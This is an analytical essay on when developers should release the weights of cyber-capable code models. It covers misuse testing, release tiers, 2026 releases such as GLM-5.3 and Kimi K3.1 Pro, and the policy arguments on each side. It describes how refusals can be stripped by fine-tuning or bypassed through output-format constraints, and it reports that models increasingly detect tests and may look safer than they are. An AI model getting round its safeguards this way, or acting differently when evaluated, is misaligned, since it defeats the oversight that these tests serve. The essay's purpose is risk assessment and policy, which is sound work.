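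A single count of harmful programs also doesn't show how serious they are. One hundred working programs could all be minor nuisances, or they could include several that encrypt a company's files. Testers should report results by severity, although smaller groups have wider confidence intervals. If only 20 of the 500 requests concern the most serious harm and none succeeds, the true success rate for such requests could still be as high as about 16%.

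The test requests may not resemble real misuse. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* used a language model to write its dangerous questions, 516 of them about cyberattacks, and another model to discard those that looked safe. Real attackers may ask for help with many small parts of a project, most of which look ordinary, and may spend hours correcting the model's mistakes. Zhang names the two other main ways of evaluating misuse: expert red-teaming, in which specialists try to get harmful results, and human uplift trials, which measure how much the model helps people. Both are slower and more expensive than sending 500 requests, but they are closer to real misuse.

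Even if none of 500 independent requests produced a harmful program, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.8% by the same method. Tse and colleagues add that leading models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which could make them look safer than they are. David Krueger, a machine learning professor quoted by Zhang, told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". A release decision also needs some facts that don't come from testing the model. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), which models the costs and benefits of releasing weights, lists the relative cost of turning a capability into attack or protection among the quantities that nobody has yet measured.

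### What do developers report?

*The Safety Gap Toolkit*, published in July 2025, found little public evidence that open-weight developers tested their models without safeguards. Meta said it had assessed its Llama models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks but published neither the methods nor the results. Alibaba's report on Qwen-2.5 included a brief test of compliance with requests about subjects such as crime and fraud. DeepSeek reported no safety evaluations for R1. OpenAI published its gpt-oss study in August 2025, but the review by Paskov and colleagues suggests that few developers had followed its example by April 2026.

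Reports often omit decoding settings too. EvalEval, which gathers published benchmark results, finds that 76% don't disclose them. That figure covers many kinds of benchmarks, so the share for safety tests could be higher or lower. These surveys also don't show whether any developer's 2026 model card reports safety results with an output constraint switched on. A builder has to check the particular model's card, and should treat a refusal rate with no stated output format as applying only to free text.

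*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends that evaluators report how people can access a model separately from how it behaves under test, and that they specify the exact version so others can repeat the tests. For a code model, a useful safety report would also give the decoding settings, the output formats, the number of attempts per request and the grader's error rate. A builder could then rerun the supported-formats test with the product's own constraint switched on and see whether the published rate changes.

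## Which release decisions follow?

A developer that has run these tests knows roughly how much its model would add to what a misuser can already do. The developer then has options besides publishing the weights or keeping them private.

| Option | What it keeps | What it gives up | Who controls decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | Private use, outside research and free adaptation | Monitoring, bans and any way back | Everyone |
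| Staged release | Time to find problems and warn defenders | Early access for most people; later, everything a full release gives up | The developer at first, then everyone |
| Downloads for approved users | Private use and deep research for a few | Wide access, and certainty that no copy leaks | Each approved user |
| Hosted access only | Monitoring, bans and patches | Private use and outside study of the weights | The host, which may offer customers some options |
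| Public weights with reduced cyber ability | Most ordinary uses of an open model | Some defensive uses | Everyone, but over a less capable model |
| No release | The developer's control over access | Nearly all benefit to outsiders | The developer |

A developer can combine these options, for instance by reducing a model's cyber ability and also staging its release.

Approved downloads give users full control of decoding and let them change the weights, so they protect the public only if the developer chooses users well and those users guard their copies. Suppose each of 50 approved organisations has a 1% chance per year of leaking the weights, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak in a year is then $1 - 0.99^{50}$, or about 40%. With 500 organisations it is over 99%. Because one leaked copy can amount to a full release, approved downloads suit small groups.

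### Where should the danger threshold sit?

Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones. In the green zone, the risk is broadly acceptable even if someone strips out the safeguards or fine-tunes the model for harm, so the developer can publish the weights. In the yellow zone, the risk is tolerable only with further measures. The developer might expand access in stages, admit vetted researchers and auditors, or host the model while deciding whether to publish the weights. A model enters the red zone when it crosses one of the framework's red lines, for example on cyberattacks or biological threats, and the developer then suspends the release until it has re-evaluated the model. If a published model turns out to belong in the red zone, the developer can no longer suspend the release, so hosts, download sites and defenders have to respond.

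Tse and colleagues classify a model by considering together where people will run it, who might misuse it, what it can do, and how well society can withstand the harm. Public weights increase the risk from the first two factors, because the model can run anywhere and nobody can exclude people who would misuse it. They therefore argue that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one.

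They give no formula, but a simple one captures the argument. Let $h(c)$ be the harm to expect from a model of capability $c$ if nobody limits its use, $s$ the share of that harm that a host's controls prevent, and $H$ the most harm that society can absorb. The two kinds of release are then acceptable when

$$\text{hosted: } (1-s)\,h(c) \le H \qquad\qquad \text{open: } h(c) \le H$$

The case for a separate threshold for open models depends on how much harm the host's controls prevent on closed ones. If they prevent 80% of it, a hosted model can be five times as dangerous as an open one before it reaches the same limit on acceptable harm. If they prevent only 10%, it can be just 1.1 times as dangerous, and there is little case for a separate threshold.

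Openness can also raise $H$, since defenders get the model too. Tse and colleagues accept this and say community efforts might allow higher thresholds over time. In the 80% case, though, defenders would have to enable society to absorb five times as much harm to cancel the difference. Tse and colleagues leave the size of the margin to the developer's judgement, so two careful developers could put the same model in different zones.

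In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) of the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, also propose tiers, but they want people outside the company to help set the thresholds. They would give government AI safety institutes the leading role because formal international standards take too long. They consider current practice inconsistent. In 2025, for example, Anthropic flagged its closed model Opus 4 as a potentially high risk for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while DeepSeek published an updated R1 that scored higher on general benchmarks. They acknowledge that those benchmarks don't match Anthropic's undisclosed risk tests, so R1 may not have been equally dangerous.

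Under the proposal by Özcan and colleagues, most models could still be fully open. For a model that exceeds a safety threshold but has clear scientific value, the developer would let only credentialed researchers download the weights, much as UK Biobank controls access to medical data. Other researchers could work with the model in a sandbox, an isolated environment that doesn't expose the weights. Özcan and colleagues also accept that some future models may be too capable for any open tier.

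Thinking Machines, which publishes models itself, proposes in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* to choose, at each step, the most open option that the evidence supports. Access to a hosted model might start with a small group, widen to the public, with monitoring, and eventually give way to open weights. Before releasing weights, the company would offer hosted fine-tuning, where customers retrain a model but never receive the weights. This is riskier than ordinary hosted access, but the provider can still watch for abuse and cut people off. Thinking Machines runs such a service, Tinker, so it has a commercial interest in this stage.

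The company applied its rule to its own models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. It ran internal tests, brought in four outside organisations, and fine-tuned versions of the models to comply with harmful requests. It found no dangerous abilities meaningfully beyond those of existing open-weight models, and reported that the outside testers found none either, so it published both models. It also considered whether Inkling would make existing abilities easier to use, because a convenient model can add risk even if it isn't the most capable.

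Thinking Machines and Özcan and colleagues differ most on what to do when the evidence is unclear. Özcan and colleagues would open a model only with credible evidence that its risks can be controlled, so they would keep the weights private when in doubt. Thinking Machines concedes that it hasn't yet worked out how uncertainty should affect a decision, or what evidence it should require before moving a model from one stage to the next. Until it does, outsiders can't check whether the company has followed its own rule.

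### What did developers do in 2026?

Z.ai staged the release of GLM-5.3, announcing the model on 14 August but holding back the weights for two weeks of further testing and work on its safety controls. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments in the meantime. Z.ai also alerted organisations to flaws in their systems before it published the weights, according to Ding and Anderson. It acknowledged that it couldn't control what people did with the model after release.

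Tse and colleagues present this release as a good example, but Z.ai co-wrote their framework, so their praise isn't independent. A two-week head start helps defenders only with flaws they can find and fix in that time.

Z.ai had also made an earlier choice about training. In its model card, *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai calls the model's cyber capability "emergent" and says it developed faster than expected. But Axios reported that Z.ai had specifically trained the model on cyber tasks to make it better at finding flaws. By Z.ai's own figures, the ExploitBench score rose from 24.4% for GLM-5.2 to 54.4% for GLM-5.3, although both models have the same base. The size of the gain may have surprised the company, but it could have chosen not to train for the skill.

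Moonshot and Tencent chose to hold back some cyber training. Moonshot said it aimed not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*. It filtered Kimi K3.1 Pro's training text and removed cyber-related material from the environments in which the model practised tasks. On Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting flaws, K3.1 Pro scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures. It failed twice as many tasks as that version but still did better than its predecessor.

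Moonshot's standard is also looser than it may sound, because "absolute frontier" seems to include closed models. An open-weight model could therefore meet the standard and still be the most capable model that a misuser can run privately.

Tencent released Hy4 on 4 November, initially without its weights. *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* (Sunil and Baptista; The Straits Times) reports that the company limited cyber training to defensive work, such as finding and helping to fix flaws, and filtered out material on exploit development, reverse engineering and penetration testing (authorised attacks that test a system's defences). Finding a flaw is useful in an attack too, so limiting training to defensive work can't remove all offensive ability. Tencent's own specialists found no sign that Hy4 posed a higher risk of helping people break into software. The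 company promised to publish the weights later, with a report on its safety tests.

Tencent had already published a preview version of Hy4, and it didn't say in its announcement whether the preview had the same limits. If the preview lacked them, anyone who wants the missing ability can keep using it, and the limits on the final version will matter only to the extent that the final version is better than the preview at other things.

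Alibaba went furthest, releasing the latest edition of its flagship Qwen series without weights, according to Ding and Anderson. They describe this alongside other Chinese companies' cuts to offensive ability but give no reason from Alibaba, which may simply have wanted to sell access. The weights of smaller Qwen models such as Qwen3-Coder-Next remain public.

The next table shows how much of this outsiders have checked.

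| Model | The developer's own evidence | Known outside checks |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | Cyber and coding scores; no safety results on the model card | Irregular and Epoch AI on cyber; KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* reports a coding test; CAISI assessed only its predecessor |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | A comparison with and without the cyber measures | General and coding ability; the joint cyber evaluation by UK AISI and CAISI covered only its predecessor |
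| Hy4 | A review by Tencent's own specialists | None of its cyber limits |
| Flagship Qwen | No published reason for withholding the weights | None of the decision |

Outsiders can measure how capable K3.1 Pro is, but they can't easily check what the filtering achieved because only Moonshot has the version that scored 90.5%. Moonshot could let a government institute test both versions without publishing the more dangerous one. Xiaojian Li, founder of the AI safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing offensive material balances cost and effectiveness well but "it's not perfect".

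### The case for openness by default

The best-known argument for open weights is Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 after the July attack. Researchers also need open weights. Thinking Machines points out that people understand how shallow refusals are only because they could study the weights directly. A ban on open weights would therefore slow research that reveals weaknesses in safeguards, including those of closed models. Tse and colleagues add that open weights let people adapt models to languages and professions that large companies neglect, and use them where data must stay on site.

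Open weights also spread power. If only a few companies could run capable models, everybody else would depend on those companies' prices, rules and judgement about which requests are acceptable. More than 230 companies and organisations had signed the industry letter defending open weights by the time Buytaert wrote his July 2026 essay on dri.es.

Buytaert would let a government block a release only with clear evidence that the answer to both of these questions is yes:

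1. Would the release make catastrophic harm much easier, compared with closed models and other available tools?
2. Would blocking it meaningfully reduce that danger?

He defines catastrophic harm as mass casualties or something comparably systemic, which excludes ordinary fraud and abuse. As of July 2026 he had seen no public evidence that an open-weight model had reached this point, though he thought one eventually would. The test applies only to blocking a release, not to the lighter duties he would place on each party.

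The second question is the harder one for supporters of restriction, because misusers may go to another supplier. If $u$ is the share of misuse that moves to another model, and $k$ is how harmful that model is compared with the blocked one, blocking prevents a fraction

$$1 - u\,k$$

of the harm. Suppose 90% of the misuse moves. If the other model is 95% as harmful, blocking prevents only about 15% of the harm. If it is 40% as harmful, blocking prevents 64%. Honest users move too, to a less capable model or a foreign supplier with weaker safety practices, and a government would have to count that as a cost. A single country's ban on a model that is slightly better than its rivals is therefore hard to defend.

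Buytaert's test has two gaps. A ransomware attack on a clinic isn't catastrophic by his definition, so such attacks could become far more common without justifying a block. He would deal with them through safeguards in products and rules on their use, but those safeguards don't apply to a private copy. The test also requires clear evidence before release, when the evidence is weakest. If a government waits for proof from real attacks, people will already have downloaded the weights.

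### The case for restriction

The main argument on the other side is that a developer can't undo a release. Z.ai can't recall downloaded copies of GLM-5.3 or the versions derived from it. At one count, the model had 410,074 downloads in a month, and its page linked to 37 compressed versions and three fine-tuned ones. One person or automated system may account for many of those downloads.

A developer that waits can still publish later, so waiting is worth something even when the model is probably safe. Let $p$ be the chance that the model has a serious danger that testing missed, $d$ the chance that a delay reveals it, and $L$ the harm that the developer would then avoid. If the delay lasts $m$ months and costs the public a benefit $b$ each month, it is worthwhile when

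$$p\,d\,L > m\,b$$

Suppose $p$ is 2%, $d$ is 25%, and the harm would equal 300 months of the model's benefits. The left side is then 1.5 months of benefit, which justifies a delay of up to six weeks. These numbers are invented, but they show why a short pause is easier to defend than a long one. There is little reason to wait if nobody uses the time to test the model or strengthen defences, because $d$ is then close to zero. The same is true if an equally dangerous model is already public, since the harm will happen anyway and $L$ is therefore small.

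The argument supports an indefinite ban only if the danger is severe and nothing learned by waiting would make the release safe.

After critics accused Anthropic of wanting a general ban on open-weight models, Dario Amodei denied it in a statement that Buytaert summarises. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good, and supported mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Three days after Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned specifically about open-weight models with cyber skills at or near the state of the art. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes the model as lending credibility to both sides.

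Buytaert and Amodei are closer in their views than they appear in the public argument. Both accept that open weights bring large benefits, and both would put duties on developers. They seem to disagree mainly over how much evidence it should take to stop a release and who has to provide it.

A rule that treats open and closed models alike would still affect them differently, because only a closed model can reasonably get credit for its provider's filters and account bans. An open-weight model could therefore fail where an equally capable closed one passes. That result would reflect a real difference in risk, but it would also favour companies like Anthropic, which is a good reason to have someone without a commercial stake run the tests.

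### What decoding control changes

These arguments apply to open weights in general. For code models, users' control over decoding adds four practical conclusions. The sources directly support the first, while the other three are inferences from the evidence on output formats and from who can act in each arrangement.

Developers should not count refusals as protection against determined misusers. Thinking Machines says that refusal behaviour "cannot be treated as a durable safeguard" for open weights because fine-tuning can remove it. Zhang, Lu and Li's work on code-format constraints supports the same conclusion for misusers who don't change the weights. Some models also refuse little in the first place. CAISI found, for example, that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed help with developing exploits. When deciding whether to publish a model, a developer should therefore treat one that refuses 98%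 of harmful requests the same as an equally capable one that refuses none.

The developer should also document how the model's safety behaviour changes with the output format. Z.ai's model card for GLM-5.3 already gives the temperature and top-p used for most of its benchmark scores, so Z.ai could list the output format beside a refusal rate.

Product builders also need safe defaults. With the weights, the developer can publish a recommended setup in which an output filter is on and the model can refuse through a separate channel, outside the required format. A builder who knows nothing about decoding would then have both protections unless they deliberately removed them. The setup won't stop a malicious operator, so it can't justify publishing a model that would otherwise be too dangerous.

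Finally, developers should ask hosts that offer output constraints to keep monitoring. Tse and colleagues rely on download sites and downstream deployers to monitor usage once the original developer loses control. Hosts should monitor the generated code and the account's behaviour, not the constraint. Moonshot could write this monitoring into the agreements that its Kimi K3 licence requires of large hosts. Z.ai can only request it, because it published GLM-5.3 under the MIT licence.

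Downstream control of decoding is another reason to stage a release. While a model is available only through the developer's service, the developer can see which output formats customers request and whether refusals hold up in those formats. If it finds a weakness, it can retrain the model or improve the documentation before releasing the weights. A developer that doesn't offer constrained decoding during the hosted stage will release the weights without having seen how this common use affects safety.

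### A worked decision

The invented model from the 500-request test is a mid-sized code model that one rented server can run. It produced a working harmful program for 2% of requests in default use, 20% in supported formats and 30% without safeguards. In this example, it has never taken over a simulated company network, and none of its harmful programs was among the most serious kinds. The best existing open-weight model produced one for 29% of the same requests without safeguards, and it needs similar hardware.

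The developer first checks these tests for anything that would rule out a release regardless of what other models can do, and finds nothing. It then considers what the release would add, using the 30% figure because someone misusing the model may remove the refusals.

The difference between 30% and 29% can understate what the new model adds, because someone misusing the models would have both. Suppose that, out of 500 requests, the new model succeeded on 150 and the old one on 145, and that both succeeded on 110 of the same requests. The new model then succeeded on 40 requests where the old one failed, or 8% of the total. Some of these 40 may be due to chance, since a model that fails once may succeed on a second try, so the developer should give the old model another attempt at them. If it succeeds on 30, only 10 requests (2%) remain that the new model may have made possible, and further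 attempts might reduce that number.

Given these facts, the developer can reasonably publish the weights. The model would be in the green zone, and withholding it would deprive honest users of a useful tool while barely affecting misusers. The 20% in supported formats doesn't change this decision, but the developer should warn builders and hosts about it before launch.

Suppose instead that the best existing open-weight model scores 12%, or 60 successes, and that 50 of these are on requests where the new model also succeeds. The new model's other 100 successes are then on requests where the existing model fails. Even if a second attempt with the existing model succeeds on 15 of them, 85 remain, which is 17% of the test. Publishing the weights would then give misusers considerable help that they couldn't get by running the existing model privately.

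The same model has moved into the yellow zone, so the developer should start with hosted access. It can give security teams early access, monitor other users, and look for weaknesses in the supported formats. Özcan and colleagues would probably let vetted researchers download the weights during this period. The developer may be right to hold the model back, but Buytaert's test still wouldn't justify a government block, because nothing in these results suggests catastrophic harm.

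The developer should also set a date to reconsider its decision. AISI found that open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind closed ones on cyber tasks, so if a closed model already scores 30%, another company may soon release an open-weight model that does too. The developer's model would then no longer be ahead of other open models, which would remove most of the reason for waiting. Small increases can still add up across releases, so the developer should compare the model with its fixed limits again, as well as with rival models.

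Alternatively, the developer could train a version with less offensive ability. If that version scored 14% without safeguards and remained good at ordinary programming, the developer could publish it and keep the original available only as a hosted model. It would need to test the new version, since removing cyber data cut Moonshot's score by only about a tenth.

Other changes to the original case move the decision differently.

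| Fact that changes | Decision |
|---|---|
| The 29% rival needs a ten-chip server, while the new model runs on a workstation | Consider staging the release, because many more people could misuse the new model privately |
| The new model takes over a simulated network without help | Suspend the release and assess it against fixed limits, whatever rivals score |
| Further training cuts harmful programs in supported formats from 20% to 5% | Publish as before, with a milder warning to builders |
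| The developer never tested without safeguards | Keep the model hosted until it has |
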